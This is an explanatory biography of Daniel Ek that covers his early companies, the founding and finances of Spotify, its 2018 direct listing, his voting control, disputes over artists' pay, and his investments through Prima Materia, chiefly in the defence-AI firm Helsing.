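# Daniel Ek: from Swedish web entrepreneur to Spotify founder and defence-technology investor

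## The early companies and the founding of Spotify, to 2008

Daniel Ek, born in Stockholm on 21 February 1983, is a Swedish businessman who co-founded the music streaming service Spotify in 2006 and ran it until the end of 2025. As of December 2026, he is its executive chairman, heading the board and keeping a working role in the company. He also co-founded the investment firm Prima Materia, and he chairs both Helsing, a German company that makes AI software and drones for armed forces, and Neko Health, which sells full-body health scans.

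The story of Ek's early years comes largely from Ek himself. The main check on it is *Spotify* (2021), a history by the Swedish business reporters Carlsson and Leijonhufvud, published in English as *The Spotify Play*. Neither founder gave them an interview for the book, so they relied on about seventy other sources, some of them anonymous, and on company accounts, shareholder lists and internal agreements. They mention in passing that Ek tended to embellish a little.

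### First jobs

Ek grew up in Rågsved, a suburb of apartment blocks in the south of Stockholm. He dates his first business to 1997, when he was 14. He told a student audience in Stanford eCorner's *A Playlist for Entrepreneurs* (2012) that consulting firms were charging "50 grand" for a web page at the time, and that he thought the work easy enough to do himself. When the orders grew, he recruited his class, teaching the pupils who were good at maths to write HTML, the code behind web pages, and those who could draw to use Photoshop. They built sites after school.

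At 16 he applied to Google for a job as an engineer and got the answer that he should come back with a degree, according to a profile that MacSurfer carried. He tried to build a search company of his own instead. It failed, but it led to a job at Jajja, a digital agency, where he worked on search-engine optimisation: changing clients' web pages so that they rank higher in search results. The money was good and the work bored him. He spent his pay on servers and television tuners, because he wanted to record every programme on every channel at once. (Accounts differ on whether the Jajja job began before or after he left school. The profile has him still a pupil.)

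Ek finished school in 2002 and enrolled in engineering at KTH, Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology. He left after eight weeks, having realised that the first year would be entirely theoretical mathematics. KTH later awarded him its Great Prize, worth 1.2 million kronor. When Larsson interviewed him for the university on that occasion and asked whether he would return to finish the degree, Ek replied that his schedule was full. Ek held a senior post at Tradera, a Nordic online auction company that eBay bought in 2006.

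### Stardoll and Advertigo

By the autumn of 2005 Ek was 22 and, according to Carlsson and Leijonhufvud, broke. He met Mattias Miksche, the new chief executive of Stardoll, for a job interview in a Stockholm pub. Stardoll, a website where girls dressed virtual paper dolls, needed someone to rebuild its technical platform. Miksche offered Ek the job of chief technology officer. Ek accepted, but as a contractor, explaining that he had something else under way that would need his time.

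Ek brought in programmers he knew, and traffic rose steeply. Within a few months Stardoll was among the largest game sites for girls between ten and seventeen, earning its money from virtual clothes and accessories. He left in May 2006. The moderator at Stanford introduced Ek as a co-founder of Stardoll, which is wrong if the book's account of the job interview is right. Later in the same talk, Ek called it only "the company I was at before".

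At his own company, Advertigo, Ek set several programmers to work in 2005 on a system that matched advertisements to places on the web and charged advertisers only when an advertisement led to a phone call from a potential customer. The natural buyer was Tradedoubler, a Stockholm company whose software tracked what people did after seeing an advertisement, so that advertisers paid for results. It bought Advertigo in March 2006 for a price that Carlsson and Leijonhufvud put at more than a million dollars.

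By the book's dates, Ek had the idea for Spotify before he had this money. He already had a plan and a likely partner in the autumn of 2005, and by the end of November he had a holding company in Cyprus through which to invest in it. In a popular version of his life, he retires on the money, finds wealth empty, and then thinks of Spotify. He does seem to have gone on a spree. Ek has recalled a sports car and a round of nightclubs, followed by a retreat to a house in the country near his mother's, where he played the guitar.

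### Martin Lorentzon's part

Ek's partner was Martin Lorentzon, fourteen years his senior, who had founded Tradedoubler with Felix Hagnö in 1999. Ek met Lorentzon on a visit to Tradedoubler's offices while developing Advertigo. They talked about search engines and advertising, and found that both had long been interested in peer-to-peer technology, in which users' computers share pieces of a file with one another instead of fetching everything from a central server.

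Tradedoubler's shares began trading in Stockholm on 8 November 2005, and Lorentzon sold stock for 96 million kronor. That winter he regularly took the metro to Rågsved, where Ek was living in his parents' old rented flat with servers and a lot of pirated material. The machines made the flat so hot that the two sometimes sat at the computers in their underwear. Ek was unsure how serious Lorentzon was. Lorentzon said he would put in ten million, and one day Ek found the money in his bank account.

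Ten million kronor was roughly a million euros at the time, but ArcticStartup, drawing on a Forbes profile, gives the seed money as 2 million. The larger figure may include later payments, since Lorentzon went on to pay for developers' salaries, offices and licences himself, and turned down investors whose terms he disliked. He was Spotify's first chairman, until 2016.

Officially, Ek and Lorentzon founded the company on 1 April 2006, Lorentzon's 37th birthday, and they sent off the incorporation papers about a fortnight later. The name came about by accident, when Lorentzon thought he heard Ek shout "Spotify" from the other end of the flat. He found no trace of the word online and bought the web addresses. Ek does not remember saying it. The explanation that the name combines "spot" and "identify" came later. They took on Andreas Ehn, the programmer who had succeeded Ek at Stardoll, as chief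 technology officer.

### The argument about piracy

Ek traces the idea for Spotify to 2002. Napster, the first big service for sharing music files for free, had shut down, and its users had moved to another, Kazaa. Ek told the Telegraph in February 2010 that he had realised "you can never legislate away from piracy". Laws could help, he said, but the only way to solve the problem was to build a service that was better than piracy and also paid the music industry.

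This rests on two further claims, both of which Ek made at Stanford. The first is that people preferred pirated music because it was the better product. In 2006 Apple's iTunes store sold songs at modest sound quality, with copy protection that restricted where the buyer could play them. From the Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, Ek could get the same song almost as fast, in full quality and without restrictions. Sweden's fast broadband helped. Ek says he had a 100-megabit connection by about 2001, a speed that nobody in his Stanford audience said they had at home eleven years later. The second claim is that the industry could earn more by making money from people who pirated music. Ek reckoned that half a billion people were getting music illegally and paying nothing, and that the industry's income would rise if advertisers paid for most of their listening and a few per cent of them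 took out subscriptions.

Spotify has offered its own evidence for this in *Adventures in the Netherlands*, a report that links the service's arrival with a fall in the number of Dutch people pirating music and cites growth of almost 20 per cent in the Swedish music industry in 2012. The company had an obvious interest in the finding, and piracy could have fallen for other reasons, such as enforcement. At Stanford, Ek made a smaller claim than the slogan suggests. He did not think anyone could stop piracy altogether, but he thought most people wanted convenience and would use a legal service if it was easy enough.

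Ek also probably did not arrive at the whole argument at once. Fortune (2023) reports that he told a podcast he had once thought a music streaming platform a "terrible idea", because the industry was "going down the drain". When he began telling Ehn about the secret project in the spring of 2006, he described a legal counterpart to the Pirate Bay, funded by advertising, and at one point talked about streaming video and other media as well as music. It sounds as if the founders, two advertising men with an interest in file sharing, were still looking for something to distribute. Ek may have sharpened the case for music in particular later, when he had to persuade record companies.

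### uTorrent

Besides downloading shared files, Ek was briefly chief executive of the business around uTorrent, a file-sharing program, in 2006, until the American company BitTorrent Inc. bought it that December. The program uses BitTorrent, a method for sending large files in which each file is cut into many small pieces and each user's computer passes on the pieces it already has. The Swedish programmer Ludvig Strigeus, not Ek, wrote uTorrent, which was released in September 2005 and was popular because it was so small and light.

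The episode came up again in November 2014, when Ek called the rival streaming service Grooveshark a pirate service and its spokesman responded by bringing up uTorrent. BitTorrent confirmed to VentureBeat that both Ek and Strigeus had been with uTorrent. VentureBeat also found a Financial Times profile according to which Ek "briefly" held the top post while Strigeus began to build Spotify. Ek was hardly the public face of the business. TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Inc Buys uTorrent*, written when the sale became public, quotes a joint announcement by Strigeus and BitTorrent's founder, Bram Cohen, and does not mention Ek. Nobody disclosed the sale price.

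Ek may have been running uTorrent because Spotify owned it. Ehn, Spotify's technical head at the time, told the Swedish news site Breakit in 2018 that Spotify bought uTorrent a few months before the December 2006 sale in order to get Strigeus, then resold the program at a large profit. Neowin's *Spotify once owned μTorrent, before it was sold to BitTorrent* relays his account, which fits the dates and would also explain why Ek's term was so short. TorrentFreak's *Spotify Reminded of uTorrent Past After Branding Grooveshark ‘Pirates’* instead has Ek and Strigeus selling uTorrent in late 2006 and then creating Spotify, which cannot be quite right because Spotify already existed as a company. Strigeus became one of Spotify's central engineers, for some years the only one working on its Windows program, and received a share of the company.

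### How a song started at once

Spotify needed what Strigeus knew. A service meant to beat piracy had to start a song about as fast as a file already on the user's disk, and a young company could not afford the servers and bandwidth to send every song to every listener itself. Kreitz (2011), in *Spotify*, a lecture that one of the company's engineers gave at KTH, goes through what happened when a user pressed play. Put together with press reports of the time, the procedure was this:

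1. The program looked in its cache, the store of recently played music on the user's own disk. If the song was there, it played from the disk.
2. If not, the program asked Spotify's servers for the first piece of the song and started playing as soon as that piece arrived.
3. While the first piece played, the program looked for other users who had the song and fetched the rest from them, going back to the servers whenever they were too slow.
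4. Towards the end of the song it began to fetch the next one.

The design thus used the expensive servers mainly for the few seconds when speed mattered most. TorrentFreak (2011) describes a hybrid of older file-sharing systems that was adapted to small files, prioritized the opening of a song, rejected slow peers and worked best at peak hours, when the most users were online to supply one another. The small size of songs made this easier; Kreitz's *Spotify*, a later version of the lecture, compares a song of about 5 megabytes with a film of 1.5 gigabytes.

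Kreitz and Niemelä (2010), both on the team by April 2007, published measurements of the service in a conference paper, *Spotify*. They found that only 8.8 per cent of the music data that users played came from the company's servers. Half of all songs started within 265 milliseconds, about a quarter of a second. That figure includes songs already in the cache, so it somewhat overstates the network's speed, but listeners noticed the delay whatever its cause.

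Spotify gave up its peer-to-peer system in 2014. TorrentFreak's *Spotify Starts Shutting Down Its Massive P2P Network* quotes the company's explanation that it now had enough servers of its own to deliver the music just as well. Peer-to-peer had let Spotify grow without much money, and by then the company could pay for the servers.

### The licences and the launch

Licensing the music took longer than building the technology. Ek says he did not know at first that he needed the record companies' permission, and that when he found out, he assumed they would gladly give it. With help from Fred Davis, a music-industry lawyer, he first asked for worldwide rights and was quickly refused. He then sought rights for Europe alone, expecting this to take three months. It took two years, according to the Forbes profile quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Most Important Man In Music*. Executives would call the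 idea interesting or ask for statistics, and Ek learned that these responses meant no.

Other figures mostly measure different periods. Ek told the Stanford audience that getting started took about two and a half years, which is the time from the founding in April 2006 to the launch. He said talks with Universal Music ran from early 2007 until October 2008.

The labels had only just accepted selling songs on iTunes for 99 cents, and still insisted on copy protection there. Ek was asking them to let people listen to everything for free, on the promise of more money later. His contact at Universal liked the plan, but the decision lay with 20 or 25 people, some of whom had sold discs all their working lives. Ek says the labels eventually agreed because he asked for so little at first. Years of piracy had left the Swedish music market tiny, so they risked almost nothing by letting him experiment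 there. The music industry also came to own part of Spotify, which gave the labels more than a promise of future income.

While the talks went on, the company tested the service on invited users. Early invitations spread among members of private file-sharing sites, TorrentFreak recalled, and these were the people Ek wanted to win over. Rasmus Fleischer, a researcher and early figure around the Pirate Bay, said in 2017 that Spotify had used pirated MP3 files for the test version. Hypebot relayed a report that a lawyer then contacted Fleischer's research team, which was about to publish a book on the company's history, and strongly suggested that they stop.

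Spotify opened to the public in October 2008 in Sweden and a handful of other European countries. Users could listen for free with occasional advertisements or pay a small subscription to remove them, a model known as freemium.

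## Ek as chief executive of Spotify, 2008 to 2025

Ek ran Spotify for seventeen years after its launch, but the company first made a full-year net profit only in 2024. It had made a small operating profit (profit before financing costs and tax) in 2021. The table gives figures for the year before Spotify went public and for Ek's last two years as chief executive. User and subscriber numbers are from the end of December.

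| Year | Monthly users | Subscribers | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 159 million | 71 million | €4.1 billion | loss of €0.4 billion |
| 2024 | 675 million | 263 million | €15.7 billion | profit of €1.4 billion |
| 2025 | 751 million | 290 million | €17.2 billion | profit of €2.2 billion |

By September 2026 the service had 788 million users and 306 million subscribers, as Cobb (2026) reported in *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*. The user count is generous because it includes everyone who has played anything in the past thirty days, for any length of time "greater than zero milliseconds".

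### How the free version pays

A Spotify subscription removes advertisements and gives listeners more control over what plays. In 2017, for instance, free users on phones could only shuffle songs, while subscribers could play any song and download music to hear offline.

The free version earns little by itself. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Spotify's *Q4 2025 Update* (2026), the company took in €518 million from advertising and had 476 million users on the free version. Its 290 million subscribers brought in €4 billion. That is roughly 36 cents a month for each free user and €4.60 for each subscriber.

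Ek kept the free version of Spotify because it produced subscribers. In its *Form F-1* (2018), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Spotify called the free version a "funnel" and reported that more than 60 per cent of new subscribers since February 2014 had come through it. Whether this is worth the expense depends on how long subscribers keep paying. In late 2017, 5.1 per cent of them cancelled each month, down from 7.5 per cent two years earlier. At the late-2017 rate, the average subscription lasts about twenty months, though this is only a rough guide because half of those who cancelled came back within a year. Spotify multiplied the average subscription length by the monthly revenue from a subscriber, and then by the fraction of that revenue left after royalties and other direct costs. The result was 3.6 times what it spent on marketing to win a subscriber, or 2.7 times once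 it allowed for the costs of the free version.

Spotify offers cheaper subscriptions to families and students for the same reason. These plans contributed to a 14 per cent fall in revenue per subscriber in 2017, but people on them cancel less often.

Ek at first expected advertisers to pay for most of the listening on Spotify and only a few per cent of users to subscribe. Nearly four in ten users now subscribe, and half do in Sweden, the oldest market. Subscriptions bring in almost nine-tenths of the revenue.

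### Why it lost money for so long

An internet company can usually serve its next million customers for much less than its first million. Spotify has this advantage with its software, but its largest cost is royalties, which rise with revenue. In 2017, royalties and the other direct costs of the service took about 79 cents of every euro of revenue. The remaining 21 cents did not cover the cost of programmers, marketing and offices.

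The €1.2 billion net loss that year makes the business look worse than it was. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders could exchange for shares. Their cost on paper rose as Spotify became more valuable. Before interest, tax and depreciation, the loss was €324 million.

Ek had little room to pay the record companies less. Even in 2025, music licensed from the three largest music companies and from Merlin, which negotiates for hundreds of independent labels, made up about 72 per cent of listening to audio supplied by labels, according to Spotify's annual report, *Form 20-F* (2026). Losing any of the big three would leave a gap in the catalogue that listeners would notice. Some of the contracts oblige Spotify to give a label terms at least as good as those it gives to others, so a concession to one label can raise what Spotify pays the rest.

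Still, the share of revenue that Spotify keeps after direct costs had risen to 33 per cent by the end of 2025. One reason is that, under some of its programmes, labels and artists accept a lower royalty on certain streams in return for help in getting a song recommended. Spotify also raised its prices from 2023, and in December of that year Ek cut about 17 per cent of the staff. The 2024 profit therefore came partly from cost-cutting as well as from growth.

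The record companies eventually did well out of the arrangement. Worldwide revenue from recorded music kept falling for six years after Spotify's launch, from $16.9 billion in 2008 to $14.3 billion in 2014. It then rose to $15.7 billion in 2016 because streaming revenue grew faster than sales of discs and downloads shrank. Spotify chose these industry figures for its prospectus, and it was not the only streaming service, but the figures fit Ek's early argument that the industry could earn more from people who had been pirating music.

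### The direct listing of April 2018

Spotify's shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 3 April 2018 through a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without the company issuing new ones or banks underwriting a sale. This was unusual for a company of its size.

In an ordinary public offering, a company sells new shares to raise money. According to Latham & Watkins (2018), the law firm that advised Spotify, a group of investment banks asks investors how many shares they want and at what price, builds an order book from the answers, and sets one price for everybody. The banks then allocate the shares, many of them to large institutions. Existing shareholders normally agree not to sell for some months, which is called a lock-up.

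Spotify sold no shares and received no money. Its investors and employees could sell up to 55.7 million shares from the first day. Instead of the usual roadshow of private presentations to institutions, Spotify's managers held an investor day that anyone could watch online, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Spotify Case Study* (2018).

Without an offering, there was no offering price either. The first price came about as follows:

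1. On the evening before, the exchange published a reference price of $132. Nobody had to trade at it. It was a starting point for traders, and it lay close to the highest price in private deals earlier that year, $132.50.
2. On the day, brokers sent the exchange their customers' orders to buy and sell.
3. A designated market maker, a trading firm with the job of keeping trade in the share orderly, worked out an opening price from these orders, in consultation with Morgan Stanley.
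4. Trading opened at $165.90.

The shares closed at $149.01, 10 per cent below the opening price but 13 per cent above the reference price. The closing price valued the company at about $26.5 billion. In March, BNN Bloomberg (2018) had put its private-market value at roughly $19 billion.

Spotify had warned investors that its share price might swing more than usual. Morgan Stanley had built no order book, so it could not tell the market maker what large investors were willing to pay, and buyers had no underwriters' price to compare their bids with. The shares fell by a tenth between opening and close, which was a fair-sized swing but hardly the disorder that Spotify's warning had allowed for.

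The method suited Spotify because it had enough cash. Its operations generated €179 million in cash in 2017 despite the losses, partly because subscribers pay in advance and rights holders receive their royalties later. It lacked a public market where early investors and employees could sell their shares. It also had a deadline, because some of the lenders who had exchanged their convertible notes for shares could undo the exchange if Spotify had not listed by 2 July 2018.

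When shares jump on the first day of an ordinary offering, the company has sold them too cheaply, and the gain goes to the investors who were allocated them. Spotify neither issued nor sold shares in its listing, so the gap between $132 and $165.90 cost it nothing, and the listing did not dilute the founders' holdings.

### How Ek keeps control

Ek was already chief executive when he succeeded Lorentzon as chairman in 2016, though some reports wrongly say he became chief executive that year. He held both posts until the end of 2025, and much of his control over the company came from his voting power.

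Before the listing, Ek held 25.7 per cent of Spotify's ordinary shares and 37.3 per cent of the votes. The difference came from beneficiary certificates, which each carry one vote but no right to dividends or other economic benefits. Spotify had issued ten certificates for every share that the founders' holding companies owned, so each of those shares came with eleven votes, while an ordinary investor's share had one. The founders cannot sell the certificates separately. If they sell a share, Spotify cancels the certificates attached to it, and the buyer gets only one vote.

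Even the 25.7 per cent overstates what Ek owned. It includes 25.5 million shares that belonged to the investment firm Tiger Global and the Chinese technology group Tencent, which had given him the right to vote on their behalf. Tencent's agreement, from December 2017, left the votes to his "sole and absolute discretion". The figure also includes shares that Ek had the right to buy but had not bought. Ek himself held about 16.2 million shares, or some 9 per cent of the company.

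| February 2018 | Share of ordinary shares | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ek | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Martin Lorentzon | 13.2% | 43.1% |
| Tencent | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Tiger Global | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Sony Music | 5.7% | 1.8% |

(Tencent's and Tiger's shares appear twice, because the rules count them both for the owner and for Ek.)

Lorentzon had more votes than Ek, but neither had a majority alone. Together they had about 80 per cent, so outside shareholders had practically no way to remove Ek as long as the two agreed. A record company that had taken shares as part of its deal with Spotify, as Sony had, gained from the company's rising value but had almost no say in running it. Spotify's annual report for 2025 still listed the founders' concentrated voting power as a risk for investors.

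### The dispute over artists' pay

Musicians had long complained that streaming paid them too little. At the end of July 2020, after Spotify published its quarterly results, Ek rejected the complaint as a "narrative fallacy" in an interview with Music Ally, a music-business news site. He said that some artists who used to do well might no longer do so, because they could not record music "once every three to four years" and expect that to be enough. He added that successful artists kept up a continuous exchange with their fans, and cited Taylor Swift's work promoting the album *Folklore*.

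Many musicians took this as a man who did not make music telling them to work harder. David Crosby called Ek "an obnoxious greedy little shit", and Mike Mills, formerly the bassist of R.E.M., was similarly rude, according to Guitar World's *Spotify CEO to musicians*. MusicRadar's *Spotify CEO* also includes more substantive objections: that musicians who hurry will make worse records, that Ek was blaming artists for a problem with the payment system, and that he had spoken while the pandemic had stopped the concerts many of them lived on.

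Ek answered the complaint about pay in the same interview. Resident Advisor quoted him as saying that he had never seen an artist say publicly that they were happy with their streaming income, though many had told him so privately, and that artists had no incentive to say it openly. He said the data showed "unequivocally" that more and more artists could live off streaming.

Ek may well have been right that more artists were making a living, but he gave no figures. That number can also rise while most artists on the service earn next to nothing, particularly when new ones join all the time. Spotify broadly sets aside a share of its revenue for music and divides it according to how often people play each rights holder's songs. Releasing more music, as Ek advised, may win one artist a larger part of this money, but if everybody does so, the total does not grow unless the extra music brings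 in new subscribers.

It is quite possible for royalties to be too high for Spotify to make a profit and too low for a musician to live on. People listened to Spotify for 211 billion hours in 2025. Divided by that number, the year's revenue comes to about 8 cents an hour, of which royalties and other direct costs took between 5 and 6. With some seventeen songs to the hour, that leaves roughly a third of a cent per song. The label and the songwriters' representatives then take their parts, so what reaches the performer also depends on contracts in which Spotify has no part. Raising the amount would take higher prices, less listening per subscriber, or a smaller share for Spotify, and in 2020 Spotify was still losing money. (Musicians turned on Ek again in 2025, this time over his investment in Helsing.)

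### The handover

On 30 September 2025, Spotify (2025) announced that Ek would become executive chairman on 1 January 2026 and that Gustav Söderström and Alex Norström would succeed him as co-chief executives. The company was then worth about $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), more than five times its value on the first day of trading.

Söderström had joined from Yahoo's mobile business in 2009 and ran product and technology. Norström had joined from the games company King in 2011 and ran the commercial side, including subscriptions. They had been co-presidents since 2023 and, according to the announcement, already largely ran the company. Ek said the change "simply matches titles to how we already operate".

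Both co-chief executives report to Ek, who advises them, decides how Spotify allocates its capital and plans its long-term future. Spotify compared his role to that of a European chairman. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify leadership update* (2025) records Ek's explanation of the comparison to analysts the same day. He said Americans tend to think of a chairman as a ceremonial figure, whereas in Europe a chairman is active in the business and may represent it to governments and important partners. He would keep an office with the co-chief executives.

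Ek also told the analysts that the two chief executives were "in charge" and would make the decisions. That is probably true of daily business, but it is harder to reconcile with the announcement on large investments or acquisitions, because capital allocation stays with Ek. The two also report to him and, given his voting power, are unlikely to overrule him on much that he cares about. Shareholders elected new directors on 10 December, and Spotify's *Form 6-K* (2025) reports 466 million votes for Norström and fewer than 8 million against. The count included the founders' certificates, so the result can hardly have been in doubt.

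Ek wrote to staff that Söderström and Norström had shown they were ready to lead. When analysts asked about the timing, he said that the two were doing very well, that he had been handing them more and more of his work, and that he was moving from "player" to "coach". He also thought he could help Spotify by spending time elsewhere. Many of its employees had been there for ten or fifteen years, and he was learning from Neko Health, the body-scan company, what it was like to build a start-up in 2025. He said Spotify was already using some of those lessons.

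Ek gave Reuters a reason that had less to do with Spotify. He wanted to help build more large technology companies in Europe.

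## Prima Materia and the investment in Helsing

Ek had announced that aim five years earlier. On 24 September 2020, in an online talk for Slush, a Nordic technology conference, he promised to put €1 billion of his own money into European start-ups over the next ten years, as Shen reported in *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek pledges over $1 billion of his personal wealth* (2020). He wanted to fund "moonshots", by which he meant companies working on difficult technology in fields such as machine learning, biotechnology, materials science and energy. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek*, a report on the talk, he said that Europe needed more "super companies" and that it frustrated him when European founders sold early to big companies from elsewhere. It would be "hypocritical", he added, to promote entrepreneurship without investing in it. (Ek had sold Advertigo early himself, though to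 a Swedish buyer.)

He had no investment firm at that point, and founded Prima Materia with Shakil Khan, an early investor in Spotify. According to Bloomberg's *Spotify’s Ek Builds ‘Insane’ $1 Billion Bet on Early Tech* (2022), they registered the firm in Sweden in late 2020 and it began operating in February 2021. The name is a term from alchemy and philosophy that means "first matter". Bloomberg put Ek's fortune at about $2.6 billion at the time, most of it in Spotify shares, so the pledge was well over a third of what he owned.

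### The other holdings

Ek made his first investment under the pledge, in the Swedish battery maker Northvolt, in September 2020, before Prima Materia was founded. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Prima Materia invested in H2 Green Steel, which set out to make steel with hydrogen instead of coal, and in outside funds, including Pale Blue Dot for climate technology and Air Street Capital for AI.

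Neko Health, which Ek founded with Hjalmar Nilsonne, sells preventive body scans and uses AI to help analyse the results. Prima Materia was one of its original backers. The company opened in Stockholm and London.

In November 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Ek was also backing Europa Fusion Industries, a British start-up. In *Daniel Ek Backs Europa Fusion, a Stealth Fusion Startup*, Faisal (2026) adds that Nantas Nardelli, a former researcher at the AI company DeepMind, founded it in February 2026. The start-up plans to compress fuel with large, precisely timed surges of current until its atoms fuse, and to do much of the early work in computer simulations before building hardware.

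### What Helsing makes

Three people founded Helsing in Munich in 2021: Torsten Reil, a former games executive; Gundbert Scherf, a former special adviser at the German defence ministry; and Niklas Köhler, an AI researcher. An army's sensors produce more data than its officers can look through. Helsing started with software that used AI to combine this data into a live battlefield map showing commanders where the threats were. In 2022, when Helsing agreed to work with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, Scherf still described Helsing as "focused purely on software and AI", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*. Helsing planned to fit the software to vehicles and systems that other companies built.

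Helsing now builds weapons itself. Its best-known product is the HX-2, a strike drone, an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and is destroyed when it hits its target. In 2025 the company bought Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian manufacturer with about 275 employees, and moved to buy Blue Ocean, its partner in underwater vehicles. Sacra's *Helsing acquires Grob to build UCAVs* explains that armed forces want suppliers that can build systems in large numbers and deliver them on time, as well as write good software. Grob gave Helsing a factory and people who knew how to make airframes.

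The most ambitious of the new products is the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet of three to five tonnes. It is meant to combine a Grob airframe with Centaur, Helsing's AI pilot, which the company also offers for crewed fighter aircraft. Helsing aimed to have the jet in production within four years. In February 2026 the German defence company Hensoldt joined the project, as EDR Magazine's *Hensoldt and Helsing join forces for CA-1 Europa autonomous combat aircraft* (2026) reports.

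Helsing has also kept its software business. In June 2026, after a Franco-German fighter project collapsed, the German government was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing to write the software that would link its future fighters, drones, satellites and sensors. The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) attributes this to documents that Politico saw.

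Ukrainian units use the HX-2 drone, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Daniel Eks försvarsbolag uppges sikta på sitt största förvärv hittills*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid. Helsing also says its technology helps defend Ukraine. It is much less clear how well the drone works or how much difference it has made at the front.

Helsing may move into cruise missiles next. In October 2026 it invested in Destinus, a Dutch company whose Ruta missiles Ukraine uses, and the two agreed to make the Ruta together in Germany. On 25 November Colliander relayed a report in the German business daily Handelsblatt, based on four unnamed sources, that Helsing was considering buying Destinus outright. Neither company has confirmed it, and Handelsblatt could not establish how far the talks had got. Experts who spoke to the paper valued Destinus at between 3 and 6 billion dollars, so the purchase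 would be by far Helsing's largest.

### Who paid for it

Helsing has paid for its expansion largely by selling new shares to private investors in a series of funding rounds.

| Date | Sum raised | Valuation of Helsing | Prima Materia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (Series A) | €102.5 million | – | €100 million |
| 2023 (Series B) | €209 million | – | – |
| July 2024 (Series C) | €450 million | – | not among the investors named |
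| June 2025 (Series D) | €600 million | €12 billion | led the round, own sum not given |
| July 2026 (Series E) | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | existing investor, not among the participants named |

(A dash means that there is no firm figure.)

Prima Materia provided nearly all of the first round, when Helsing was a few months old and had little to show. This was probably Ek's most important contribution to the company, since by 2025 many others were willing to invest. The June 2025 round also included the investment firms Lightspeed, Accel, Plural and General Catalyst and the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek leads $690m+ funding round for AI drone maker*. Many headlines nevertheless attributed the whole €600 million (about $700 million) to Ek alone. Some reports also give the valuation as $12 billion, apparently mistaking euros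 for dollars.

Press reports disagree about Prima Materia's part in the 2026 round. Helsing (2026) names ten participants in its announcement, starting with Dragoneer and Lightspeed, and mentions Prima Materia only in a separate sentence about existing investors. The list may be incomplete, so Prima Materia may have invested more, but it did not lead the round. In May, SiliconANGLE's *German defense tech startup Helsing in talks over $1.2B funding round* (2026) had cited a Financial Times report of a smaller round at the same valuation.

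Colliander, citing earlier reports, puts Prima Materia's stake at about 17 per cent. A stake of that size would be worth around $3 billion at the July valuation, more than Ek's fortune in early 2022. The new shares may have since reduced the percentage.

Ek joined Helsing's board with the first investment, in November 2021, and was its chairman by June 2025. He now shares the post with Tom Enders, who used to run the aircraft maker Airbus. The founders also sit on the board.

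### Ek's case for military AI

Ek announced the first investment on Twitter on 9 November 2021. In the post, which SpitFireHipHop reproduced, he called the Helsing team "ambitious, ethical, & driven by a mission to help build a thriving society". In his press statement, he said that AI would play a key part in the progress of society and that Europe had an opportunity to lead in building it "in an ethical, transparent, and responsible manner". Apart from the company's name, hardly anything in either statement indicated that the investment was related to war.

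In June 2025 he was much more direct. "The world is being tested in more ways than ever before," he told the Financial Times, adding that there was now an enormous realisation that "AI, mass and autonomy" were driving the new battlefield. By mass he presumably meant large numbers of fairly cheap weapons in place of a few expensive ones, and by autonomy weapons that need less human guidance. He said the implications for the war in Ukraine and any later war were hard to overstate. Mixmag's *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek becomes chairman of AI military start-up* also quotes him on Helsing's change from a software company to an "all-domain, AI software and hardware company", one that works on land, at sea and in the air. In the press release he argued that Europe needed such technology for its "strategic autonomy", meaning the ability to defend itself without depending on others.

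Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between the two sets of remarks and made the second argument much easier to make. If Russia uses such weapons, a European army without them is at a disadvantage, and if only American companies make them, Europe depends on the United States. This argument supports Europe having the weapons, but it does not settle who should be allowed to buy them or how far a machine should choose its own targets. The word "ethical" in the 2021 statement would need a definite meaning on those two questions.

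Helsing's main public commitment is to serve democracies. In 2023 Wired asked whether it would sell to countries whose governments had stripped judges of their independence and cracked down on gay and transgender people, but got no answer, according to The Fader's *Spotify’s Daniel Ek secures €600 million investment in A.I military drone company* (2025). Ek told the Financial Times that he was sure people would criticise the investment, but that he was not concerned and was "100 per cent convinced that this is the right thing for Europe".

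### The musicians' protests

The first protest began within weeks of the 2021 investment. Darren Sangita, a producer of psychedelic electronic music, took his work off Spotify and urged people on Twitter to cancel their subscriptions. "Music is NOT War!" he wrote in a post quoted in The Line of Best Fit's *Artists urge Spotify users to cancel subscriptions after CEO invests*. Some listeners moved to the streaming service Tidal or to Bandcamp, where musicians sell their recordings directly. In REDEF's *Daniel Ek, Defense Tech and Why Some Artists Have Joined a Call*, Sangita calls himself "a zed-list music celebrity". Better-known acts such as the electronic musician Skee Mask joined later, but the movement stayed small.

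The 2025 protest was larger, and by then Helsing was making attack drones. The American rock band Deerhoof announced in June that it was leaving Spotify. Xiu Xiu, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, Hotline TNT, Godspeed You! Black Emperor and others followed over the summer. Most were independent acts, but Massive Attack, who had nearly eight million monthly listeners on Spotify, were under contract to Universal and had to ask the label to remove their music. They announced their departure on 18 September. In November, more than 160 musicians and bands from the Basque Country began their own boycott.

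Deerhoof's *Bye Spotify* is the fullest statement of the objections. It is angry and often abusive about Ek, but it concedes more than most protest statements do. The band supports Ukraine's independence, does not blame Ukrainians for using AI weapons, and grants that Helsing's drones might be saving lives. It objects that musicians never agreed to take part, and that Helsing says little about its customers, has not defined "democracy", and could sell to a government that passes the weapons on. Deerhoof also expects the technology to spread, as earlier weapons did, and points out that a company that depends on arms sales does badly in peacetime. The band fears that giving computers more control over violence leaves less room for compassion and remorse.

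The objections about customers and resale are the hardest for Helsing to answer, because doing so would require a binding rule or a list of buyers. The objection about profit is weaker than the band thinks, since it applies to every private arms manufacturer, including those that supply Ukraine with ordinary shells.

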